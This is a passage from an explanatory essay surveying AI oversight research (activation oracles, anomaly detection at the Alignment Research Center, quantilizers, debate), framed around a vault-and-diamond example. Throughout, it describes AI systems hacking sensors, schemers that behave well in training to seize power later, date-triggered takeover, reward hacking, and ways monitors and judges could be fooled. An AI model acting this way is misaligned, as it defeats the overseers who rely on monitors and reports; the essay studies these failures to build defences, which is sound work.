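They trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions a chatbot was following, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. This resembles the strategy Christiano and colleagues start with, which is to train on questions with known answers and hope the result carries over to harder ones.

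To find out whether it did, Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on twenty models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside a model. It also did better than earlier internal methods on other models, which had learned to act on a user's gender while denying that they knew it. The secret words never appeared in the text the models were processing, so a reporter that only imitated someone reading that text should have done badly. This is some evidence that the oracle was translating, though it missed the secret word about four times in five.

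The test depends on human concepts, because the researchers planted the secrets and chose ordinary ones like "moon" and "gold". It can't show whether an oracle would correctly describe something people have no word for. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also identifies problems with the original conversational data and with the task of guessing nearby words, and proposes partial remedies, such as better conversations and activations from several layers at once.

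*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method that trains two language models together on activations, without human answers to questions about them. A verbaliser turns a model's activation into a written description, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the descriptions turn out to read like plausible accounts of what the model is doing.

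This closely resembles the prize entrants' idea of having a second AI recover the predictor's state from the reporter's answers, so the worry about codes applies here as well. Let V be the verbaliser and R the reconstructor. Let π be a rule that rewrites descriptions reversibly, for example by exchanging "diamond" and "potato" wherever they occur. Now apply π after the verbaliser and undo it before the reconstructor. For any activation *x*,

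R(π⁻¹(π(V(*x*)))) = R(V(*x*)).

The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but every description that mentioned diamonds now mentions potatoes instead. The score doesn't use human concepts, so it doesn't measure whether the words have their usual meanings. The usual meanings are more likely because both parts are language models, which have already learned how people use words.

Researchers therefore need another way to check the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents outperformed agents with other tools and could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data. Here again, the people who built the test knew what was wrong with the model and could describe it in human terms.

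Even an imperfect tool of this kind could help the vault's owner by exposing some thefts that the camera misses. But if her search procedure chooses plans *because* the tool describes them as safe, it may select plans that fool the tool, just as it may select plans that fool the camera.

### Teaching people the machine's concepts

People can also try to learn a machine's concepts. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned only by playing against itself. They searched its activations for concepts that didn't seem to appear in human play, and kept those that another network could learn from examples. They then showed four grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. Afterwards, all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before in new positions based on the same concepts.

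Nobody had to find an existing word for any of these concepts, even for the final check, which only compared the players' moves with AlphaZero's. Four players is a very small sample, though, and a player might choose the same move for a different reason. Chess also makes the problem easier, because its rules define winning. In the vault, a plan can produce the right sensor reading without saving the diamond. And if gradient descent acquires knowledge more efficiently than science does, people may not be able to learn a machine's concepts as fast as the machine acquires them.

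John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people should coin new words for machine concepts, and for human concepts that they want machines to learn. Using an old word for an unfamiliar concept can make people think they understand it when they don't. In one demonstration, the researchers added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained the word's internal representation so that using the word in a prompt controlled the length of the response. Length can be checked by counting, but to teach a model a word for "plans that really keep the diamond safe", the vault's owner would first have to know which plans those were.

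## Monitors that flag departures from normal reasoning

A monitor could avoid translating what the predictor has worked out by using the anomaly check introduced earlier, which raises an alarm when the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond for an unusual reason. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, compared this to a factory whose staff can't define a bad widget but know that their average widget is good. They can measure every widget and set aside those far from average. Mechanistic anomaly detection, as the center calls its check, does the same with the steps of a network's computation. It is the clearest attempt to do without shared concepts, because the monitor doesn't need a concept of what has gone wrong.

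### How the check works

The vault's owner begins with cases where the diamond appears safe because it is, and she needs to explain why the predictor forecasts a steady diamond in them. The Alignment Research Center wants an explanation in terms of the network's weights and inputs. For example, the predictor might track atoms, and the atoms of a solid object stay in place and reflect much the same light from one frame to the next. It is also true that the predictor forecasts a steady diamond because training rewarded it for matching real footage, but that explanation is useless here because it would also explain why the predictor correctly forecasts the footage from a hacked camera.

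The center doesn't expect to prove such things about a complex network. It hopes to use heuristic arguments, which are estimates that start from simple assumptions and improve when someone points out a fact the assumptions missed. The usual starting assumption is that things are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In Xu's example, a diamond is present half the time, and a camera and a scale each detect one in 50% of cases. If the two sensors were independent, both would detect a diamond in 25% of cases, but in fact both do so in 50%. The missing part is their covariance, which measures how much they vary together:

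P(both) = P(camera) × P(scale) + covariance = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

The heuristic argument is that the diamond causes this covariance by setting off both sensors. Unlike a proof, the argument might have to change if someone pointed out another fact.

The monitor must then decide whether the explanation covers a new case. This is hard because an explanation can have many parts, and even carefully chosen clean cases may include a little tampering. The center proposes picking a small number ε that is larger than the share of bad reasons among the clean cases. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the clean cases might be the full set of good reasons. The monitor raises an alarm if it finds such a set that doesn't cover the new case.

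Suppose the diamond's presence accounts for 99.95% of the clean cases where both sensors detect a diamond, and simultaneous glitches account for the other 0.05%. With ε at 0.1%, the monitor can leave out the glitches, but not the diamond's presence, and still account for enough cases. It therefore flags any new case that depends on glitches. However, it would also flag a case that depended on a good reason that was equally rare in the clean cases.

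A monitor can flag an anomaly without predicting what it would lead to. Filan and Xu discuss an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over the world. If training covers only the first 40 days, the explanation for its good behaviour includes the fact that the check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and the monitor can raise an alarm without having any concept of a takeover. But the same rule might flag a harmless AI trained in 2023 when it first encounters the year 2024.

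### Where human concepts come in

These monitors need example cases that people know are free of sensor hacking. Xu suggests starting with an untrained network, whose actions are too random to hack every sensor, and checking whether a trained network gets its results for the same reason. He adds that people would still need some way to know, at some point, that the AI isn't hacking the sensors.

The owner also has to decide which departures matter. In Xu's phrase, she wants the diamond to appear on camera "for the normal reason" but to be in the vault "for any reason". Filan imagines that the devil turns up and the AI can keep the diamond safe only by beating him at chess. If the AI has only ever built walls to keep out robbers, playing chess is just as new as hacking the camera. The owner would welcome the chess, which changes why the diamond is in the vault, but not the hacking, which changes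 why it appears on camera. With only one sensor, the clean cases don't show how to tell these two kinds of change apart.

Two sensors might show it. Xu imagines five levers that cost $1 each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, the fourth turns on one sensor, and the fifth turns on the other. Fooling both sensors costs $2 and building the wall costs $3, so a search for the cheapest plan would choose to fool them. To prevent this, the monitor looks for a partial explanation that covers nearly all the clean cases and also covers each sensor's reading in the new case. It then asks whether that explanation has to account for the two readings occurring together:

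- If the AI builds the wall, each sensor detects a diamond because one is there. No explanation can cover the clean cases without the fact that a diamond sets off both sensors, so it must account for the two readings together.
- If the AI pulls the last two levers, each reading has its own separate cause. Both kinds of interference almost never happened together in the clean cases, so the monitor can leave out that coincidence. The explanation then no longer accounts for the two readings together, and the monitor raises an alarm.

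With this method, the owner only has to pick two sensors that normally agree because a diamond is there, so she doesn't have to define "diamond". But the method relies on something close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the diamond's presence has to be the common cause of the two readings in the predictor's computation. Filan objected that an AI's plan to fool both sensors is also a common cause of their readings. Xu replied that the explanation must include how the AI fools each sensor, though he admitted he found this part confusing.

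There may also be no way to tell the good reason from the bad one by examining the predictor's computation. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test a number n, you pick a smaller number a and check whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Someone who knew only this test and searched for a large prime with some rare property might find a number like 561 instead and have no practical way to notice.

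People had Fermat's test for primes for many years before they found better tests. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original vault report, guessed there was a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart well enough to rule out tampering. If they can't, a direct translator fails too, because training can't produce a reporter that makes a distinction no efficient program can make.

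### Objections from a former researcher

David Matolcsi worked on these ideas at the center from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of them. He explained why in a series of posts called *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025).

One of Matolcsi's objections concerns good plans that look strange. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and none of the clean cases involved nanobots. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of the "usual" reason for the diamond being there would include this battle and still exclude a hacked camera.

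The center had already acknowledged in 2022 that if nobody tries to steal the diamond in the clean cases, a clever defence against a robber could look as suspicious as tampering. Matolcsi expects constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brings a new type of drill, while his former colleagues expected them only in more outlandish situations. He isn't sure they really disagree, because nobody has an algorithm that would settle the question. Another researcher at the center replied that false alarms were among the objections that worried him most.

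To avoid arguing about what counts as an anomaly, the center often studies an easier problem. It assumes that people have a trusted model, T, that reasons well but very slowly, and a faster model, U, that they don't trust. An anomaly is then any case where U does something T wouldn't. The monitor has to detect these cases without running T, since otherwise U's speed would be no use. The definition is clear, but only because it uses T's behavior as the standard for U, which makes T a trusted input, like the clean cases.

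Matolcsi doubts that having T would help much. In his example, U is a strong chess program and T searches every possible continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching U's activations with parts of that search. Without such a match, it's unclear how to explain why they agree, or how to detect when U makes a bad move on purpose. He thinks more realistic cases are similarly hopeless. For example, U might answer in a single pass through its network, while T writes out long chains of reasoning and looks things up on Google.

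This is a strong argument against matching the two models part by part, but a weaker one against predicting results. If a monitor could estimate U's chance of winning from U's weights, that estimate should fall when U starts to play badly on purpose, even if nothing in U resembled an exhaustive search.

Matolcsi's objection about scheming seems harder to answer. A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training only because doing so helps it gain power later. When it betrays people, it acts for the same reason as before, to gain power. It may even have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, in which case the betrayal isn't entirely new.

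A more detailed explanation might catch the schemer. The schemer behaves well in training because betrayal wouldn't work yet, just as the other AI's good behaviour depends on the date. When betrayal could work, the explanation changes. But a monitor that flags every change at this level of detail will also flag many harmless ones, and Matolcsi sees no reason to assume that some intermediate level would catch the schemer without flagging many harmless changes.

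### Half-finished tampering

The center responds to the nanobot problem by arguing that tampering tends to be fragile. Suppose the AI protects the diamond without tampering with the cameras, and we use the predictor to see what would happen if the AI carried out only half of its plan. The robber might take the diamond, but all the cameras would show the same empty pedestal. If the plan is to hack two cameras and the AI hacks only one, their images will conflict. The monitor could therefore test versions of a plan with different parts left out, and raise an alarm if any version leads to conflicting images.

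This could approve the nanobot defence without treating it as normal. It also replaces a difficult human concept with a much simpler one, since deciding whether two pictures could show the same room is easier than deciding whether a diamond is really safe. But Matolcsi describes cases where it would give the wrong answer:

| The AI's plan | Full plan | Half the plan | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the vault | Cameras agree | Cameras agree | No, correctly |
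| Hack both cameras | Cameras agree | Cameras disagree | Yes, correctly |
| Hire people to hack both cameras | Cameras agree | Cameras probably agree | No, wrongly |
| Protect the diamond and both cameras from a robber who hacks cameras | Cameras agree | Cameras disagree | Yes, wrongly |

The check fails if the AI hires hackers, because half of the AI's own plan may be to write half an email, and the hackers will then either do the whole job or do nothing. The center suggests leaving out parts of the explanation instead, such as the fact that the hackers will hack the second camera. However, an honest plan also depends on facts like gravity being constant, and Matolcsi has no idea whether leaving out that fact would make the predicted pictures contradict each other.

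The center acknowledges that a robber who hacks cameras is a weakness, but it has no solution. Trying every partial plan would also take too long, since a plan with 30 steps has about a billion partial versions. Matolcsi worries less about this, because a program could probably search them efficiently.

### Tests on real networks

Nobody has yet built a monitor that works from explanations like these. Researchers have instead tested a statistical substitute, which records a network's activations on trusted examples and flags new cases whose activations look unusual. Many of these tests use the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, the distance of a new activation x is

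d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

A deviation counts for more if it is in a direction in which the trusted activations hardly vary.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used "quirky" models like those described earlier, but with one group of names that prompts correct answers and another that triggers a faulty rule. They fitted detectors using only easy questions with names from the first group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random faulty-rule case as more unusual than a random normal case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

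The best type of detector averaged about 0.85 across tasks for Mistral 7B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B. On every arithmetic task, at least one detector scored above 0.97. But on the task of judging a text's sentiment, none scored above 0.76 for either model. No detector worked well for both models on every task.

On average, the detectors did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. This is encouraging for the vault, because the owner needs a detector that works even when the picture looks the same whether or not the diamond is there. But the names may explain part of this success. Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version with only two names, "Alice" and "Bob", which suggests that the detectors were partly responding to an unfamiliar name instead of a different way of reasoning.

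*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of monitor. A guard model judges whether a conversation is safe, while an anomaly detector measures how much it differs from the training data. Feng and colleagues trained their own monitors on data that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour, including jailbreaks, scheming and lies about using software tools, so that these failures would be new to the monitors. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

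With one mid-sized model, the guard alone caught 38.8% of the new failures on average. Adding two anomaly detectors, one based on Mahalanobis distance and the other on how surprising the text was, raised this to 45.7%. Detection of jailbreaks rose from 46% to 70%, but detection of insecure code rose only from zero to 0.6%.

False alarms were a bigger problem. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of them, although the guard alone flagged none. Adding 20 of the Swahili conversations to the detector's trusted examples cut this to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught as many real failures. A few examples can therefore be enough to fix false alarms, if someone can read the flagged conversations and see that they are harmless. This fix doesn't help much with the nanobot battle, because the owner may be unable to tell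 whether the plan is harmless.

These detectors also measure something cruder than the center had in mind. Feng and colleagues took activations from the guard model as it read each conversation, so an unusual result is better evidence about the conversation than about how the assistant reasoned.

A monitor can examine a model's own reasoning more directly, but it is usually trained to detect something specific. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained classifiers on activations from two versions of a language model, one trained on ordinary examples and the other on examples of reward hacking. They then tested the classifiers on versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of example. Measured against GPT-4o's labels for the answers, the classifiers' F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.95, where 1 would mean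 no false alarms and no misses. The tasks differ too much from those in the other studies for a direct comparison. This approach needs labelled examples of the failure, which a concept-agnostic monitor is meant to do without.

### Estimating the chance of catastrophe

The Alignment Research Center now puts most of its effort into predicting behaviour from a network's weights. Mike Winer, one of its researchers, describes the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). The center would watch a model's training, use what it learned to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to bring that estimate down. The plan has five ingredients:

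1. Estimators that predict a network's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs will resemble tested ones.
2. Tools that find structure in the weights as training creates it, and turn it into advice for the estimators.
3. A way to deal with real inputs, such as people's messages to a chatbot, that have no neat mathematical description.
4. Something to align the model to, in the form of a mathematical function that scores its outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are.
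5. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which is optional.

Winer illustrates the first ingredient with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of the numbers and their scores add up to 40. Ordinary sampling assumes that the other numbers are like those in the sample, so the estimate would be 40/1,000, or 0.04. Winer instead presumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. The unchecked scores are then expected to add up to zero, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

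The first assumption is dangerous for an AI that may behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it. The second can also be badly wrong, since a trained network's parts are far from random. The hope is that whenever such an estimate fails, some structure in the network explains why, and someone can add that structure as advice.

Winer thinks the center needs to watch training because the structure of a finished network might be too hard to find. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them after training would be no more useful than running the network.

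So far, the center has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also uses such estimates to train one network to imitate another, though this didn't beat ordinary training. Trained networks are much harder. The center's *AlgZoo* collects tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, and the largest one its researchers think they more or less understand has 32.

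Work on anomaly detection is mostly on hold. Winer doesn't know how it would work and doubts that anyone else at the center could explain it, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic. But he calls the fourth ingredient, a definition of "catastrophe", the most neglected part of the agenda. An estimator needs this definition to work out the probability of a catastrophe, and no concise set of mathematical rules captures what people care about. The options Winer discusses rely on a person's later judgement instead, but the center has done little to develop them.

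### Christiano's bet

Christiano returned to lead the center in 2026 and explained why in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026). He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. His main worry is that training may teach models to avoid getting caught. A model whose goal is to behave well and one whose goal is to avoid a penalty can look identical in every test, so penalizing bad behaviour can't distinguish them, but an estimate based on how the model works might.

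The plan assumes that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, and that finding those explanations is not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true, as surprising patterns in mathematics and physics nearly always turn out to have explanations. He gives the second less than a 50% chance. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He thinks few other projects offer even that much, and that if the plan fails, there is a good chance of finding out within a year.

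Christiano has also answered some of Matolcsi's objections. In 2025, the center thought it might have to accept some facts about a network's reasoning without explanation, such as a chess program treating a queen as worth nine pawns. Matolcsi asked what would then stop "the model tells the truth" from being accepted the same way. Christiano replied in 2026 that the center now aims to explain everything that is purely computation, and to learn facts from data only when they concern the outside world, such as "Obama" often following "Barack". This makes the aim clearer but much more ambitious.

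An estimator wouldn't need a concept of scheming either. Christiano explains that people could ask it how likely they would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. Its estimate should rise sharply when the model starts trying to take over, even though nothing in the estimator represents "trying".

This wouldn't work if the takeover left nothing for an investigation to find. People would then have to ask about what causes their observations, such as the diamond itself, and not just about what they would observe. Christiano has some ideas about how to do this but says they are "far from a complete story". The owner might therefore not know how to ask about the diamond, even if the estimator is extremely good at predicting what the camera will show.

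One reader objected that a model's computation doesn't determine which of its features matter to people. For example, following an instruction to the letter can be helpful or negligent, depending on what the person wanted. The objection is right, but the estimator is still worth using because people can specify what matters to them in their questions. That information has to come from them, so better explanations can't make up for a badly chosen question.

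### How much translation remains

If the center's methods worked, explaining a model would need far less translation than reading its thoughts, because nobody would have to name its concepts. For anomaly detection, people would have to judge whether the diamond was really there, but only in ordinary cases they could inspect, and a few mistakes would do no harm as long as they stayed below ε. The monitor could also raise an alarm before anyone carried out a dangerous plan.

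Deciding what to look for is as hard as before. When the monitor flags the nanobot defence, someone has to judge whether it is a rescue or a theft, even though the situation is unlike any in the clean cases. The newer plan needs a definition of catastrophe that covers such situations in advance. If the definition leaves out some kind of disaster, training a model to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe can bring the estimate to zero while leaving the model capable of causing that disaster.

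## Trusted human examples and judgements

People can often recognise a catastrophe that they couldn't have defined in advance. Some schemes therefore use examples from people instead of definitions. The examples may be demonstrations (things people actually did) or judgements, such as which of two answers is right. The AI then has to work out what to do in cases the examples don't cover.

### Acting like a person, but better

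An AI told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash, because nobody mentioned crashes in its goal. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this example to introduce the quantilizer, an agent Jessica Taylor designed there to avoid such unintended results.

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution γ, which might give the probability that a person would take each possible action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of γ's total probability. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ. An action *a* that it keeps has probability γ(*a*)/q, and the others have probability zero. So if Q is the quantilizer's distribution and *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 is the harm an action does,

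Σ Q(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if it sampled from γ, or 100 times when q = 0.01. At that setting, if one in a million of the trusted actions would cause a disaster, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 choices.

This holds for every possible *c*, so nobody has to define harm or know what kinds of harm are possible. The vault's guards almost never doctor the camera, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour would rarely do it either, even if it got the highest score, whereas an agent that maximised the score would do it every time. Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions doesn't give the same guarantee. As *When to use quantilization* explains, an agent that maximises the adjusted score still settles on one action, and that action could be the harmful one.

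But a 0.01-quantilizer does only about as well as a person's best attempt out of a hundred. Companies already do something similar when they generate N answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score, which makes no answer more than N times as likely as it would be in a single sample. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this method is still open to reward hacking if the scores are accurate only for typical answers.

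The guarantee helps only if ordinary actions are rarely disastrous. If 1% of them were, the limit on a 0.01-quantilizer's chance of disaster would be 100%. Long sequences cause a similar problem. Suppose three harmless-looking steps together leave the vault open, and guards take all three once in a million shifts. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 can make that sequence 100³, or a million, times more likely, so it might leave the vault open on every shift.

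Treating the whole shift as a single action brings the factor back to 100, but the agent then gets only one selection from the top 1% per shift, so it improves less on what people do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by assuming that the harms from different steps are independent. Someone would have to know that this holds for the harms people care about, and it doesn't hold in the vault.

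### When the trusted distribution is a guess

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. In practice, a model would probably learn γ from records of what people did, and those records may omit something important. For example, guards might switch off the camera for repairs only after asking a colleague to watch the door. If the log shows only that they switched off the camera, an imitator could learn to do so without asking anyone to watch the door.

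Even with complete records, an imitator may not have enough data to rule out an action that guards would never take. If it gives that action a probability of 0.1%, a 0.01-quantilizer could take it 10% of the time.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how a related method can fail badly. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while limiting its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from an imitator of human text. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave and favours simple ones. One such hypothesis is that people will go on as before until some new kind of event occurs, and from then on will do whatever earns the most reward. It fits the records perfectly, because the event hasn't happened yet, and it takes only a little more code than the correct hypothesis.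 The imitator must therefore give it some weight. An agent can wait for the event and then pursue reward almost without restraint while adding little KL divergence.

More data helps very little. It covers events that have already happened, but simple new ones keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found.

Cohen and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations, rewarding it for how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent started from Mixtral, a 2023 language model, and had to stay within a fixed KL divergence from it. With a limit of 20 nats (a unit of information), the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and silence counted as neutral. With a limit of 10 nats, it stayed silent less consistently. Even 10 nats lets an agent routinely do something Mixtral would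 do in about one conversation in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are repeatedly silent even that often. Another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rated Mixtral's original conversations above those of the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. The experiment shows an agent staying close to an imitator while probably moving a long way from the people the imitator was imitating, though silence is not a catastrophe and the experiment doesn't confirm every step of the theory.

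As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that can ask for help. For each action, it takes the *lowest* probability that any sufficiently credible hypothesis gives. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is its chance of asking a person what to do. As long as the correct hypothesis is among the credible ones, the imitator is never more likely to take an action than real people are, so a quantilizer based on it would keep its guarantee. The imitator also asks less often as it learns. But it needs an impossible amount of computation, and Cohen and colleagues don't know how to approximate it well.

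### Letting a weak judge decide hard questions

People can judge many things they couldn't have done themselves, but an AI's work may be too complex for anyone to judge directly. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs debate the work in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a software project. One AI writes the code and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The two AIs narrow their disagreement to whether the installed version of a library matches its documentation, which the judge can check quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

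A dishonest debater can exploit this process by breaking a false claim into parts so that nobody can find the false part. Suppose Alice says a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, but to identify the false claim he would have to find a factor, which may be practically impossible.

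In prover-estimator debate, Alice breaks her claim into parts and Bob estimates the probability that each is true, so he no longer has to find the flaw in her argument. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to assess. If one of ten parts is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't reliably say which of his estimates is too high, so she gains little from lying.

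Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all the parts and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the parts make only a small difference to the conclusion. They also prove that Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without vastly more computation than she uses. But an honest Alice may lose with a correct but unstable argument, such as a long proof in which every step matters. A 2026 revision corrects an error in the original main theorem that came from the definition of stability.

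*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) obtains a stronger result with a simpler protocol. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by picking one of the 66 at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, Bob wins by pointing out that one mistake would overturn her conclusion.

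When the papers themselves need debating, Bob's chances at each level multiply. With five levels and a one in four chance at each, he has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching Alice in a single debate, and a more than 99% chance over 5,000 debates. Checking every branch would take 99⁵ judgements, or about 9.5 billion. On every question, each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

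### What the theorems assume about the judge

All these proofs treat the judge as an oracle, a function *O* that answers simple questions with yes or no, and they define the right answer to the original question in terms of *O*'s answers. The proofs hold for every possible judge, so they can't show that a particular judge has the right concept. For example, they apply equally to *O*′, a judge who thinks "the diamond is in the vault" means that a diamond is visible on camera. If the camera is hacked, honest debaters will help this judge reach the wrong conclusion.

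Real instructions also leave this sort of thing open. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is about training on feedback from AI judges. Under its instructions, a solution to a maths problem may cite standard results without proof but not advanced ones, and the judge decides which results are standard.

Systematic errors are again harder to deal with than random ones, since a debater can learn them. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), imagined a judge who finds any claim with a negative tone improbable. Alice, the debater who writes the claims, can choose their tone. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big problem, and that it can make the answer unsafe even if the debate works perfectly.

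*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) considers a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. It proposes letting one debater, Bob, change the judge's answers to any questions he chooses, up to that fraction of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can then win only with an argument that survives any such set of errors. One commenter worried that this makes Alice's task hopeless, because so few of all possible questions bear on her claim that Bob could change the answers to every one of them.

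The error rate ε also depends on which questions people are asked. They may be wrong about only 0.1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters ask them much stranger ones. If no question comes up more than *k* times as often in debates as in ordinary life, the judge is wrong at most *k*ε of the time, which is 10% for ε = 0.1% and *k* = 100. This is the same inequality as for a quantilizer, but debate has no built-in limit on *k*. Researchers can at least see which questions the debaters ask, so they could look for signs that these have become too unusual.

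It is unclear how to measure ε on questions with no answer key. One reply to Irving's post suggested comparing ordinary judges with larger teams of experts who take more time. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, but this measures usefulness more than how often people are wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explicitly relies on similar error rates. Its guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly, and users of the method must supply both rates. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still lists protection against systematic human error as an open problem for debate.

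Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate improved people's judgements but not those of weaker AI models. Experiments with an AI judge may therefore be a poor guide to how well debate would work for people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which debate did better than three other kinds of oversight, though all four worked less well as the AI being overseen became stronger. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in prover-estimator debate, and the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stopped giving useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and how models learn. But their models had only about a billion parameters, so stronger ones might behave differently.

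### Is checking easier than producing?

Debate would probably fail if people were bad at recognising good work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that most of his disagreements with Christiano come from their differing views on how well people can do this. As he understands it, Christiano thinks checking a solution is generally easier than producing one, so people can hand alignment research to AIs and judge the results. Wentworth thinks this view is almost certainly wrong.

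His evidence comes from his own house, where he expects that researching almost anything, such as his refrigerator or desk chair, would reveal flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't know to look for them when he bought the item, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. He expects AI research to have hidden flaws for the same reason.

One commenter replied that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't noticed. Buyers have little time for each purchase, and they still do far better than if they made everything themselves. This seems right about refrigerators, and it may be all Christiano needs, since delegation can be worthwhile without being perfect. But a refrigerator's flaws are usually minor, and its manufacturer isn't searching through millions of designs for whatever the buyer will approve. *Automated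 Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training AIs to satisfy reviewers skews their mistakes toward the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

The discussion also turned to NP, the class of computational problems whose solutions are quick to check. If someone claims to have factored a large number, for example, you can check by multiplying the factors. Wentworth answered that most real problems aren't like this. Even if an AI gave him a formal proof that a certain refrigerator was best for him, he said, he couldn't tell whether it made the right assumptions about his values. Another commenter objected that nobody has stated choosing a refrigerator as a computational problem, so it isn't an example of one that is hard to check.

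Checking can be easy once there is a clear standard, but Wentworth's refrigerator example shows how hard it can be to supply one. In some of his other examples, the standard is clear but evidence is missing. If a product needs 100 workers to do their jobs correctly and it fails, a worker may be unable to tell whether his own part was to blame, even though everyone agrees on what the part should do. A debate might help to find that evidence.

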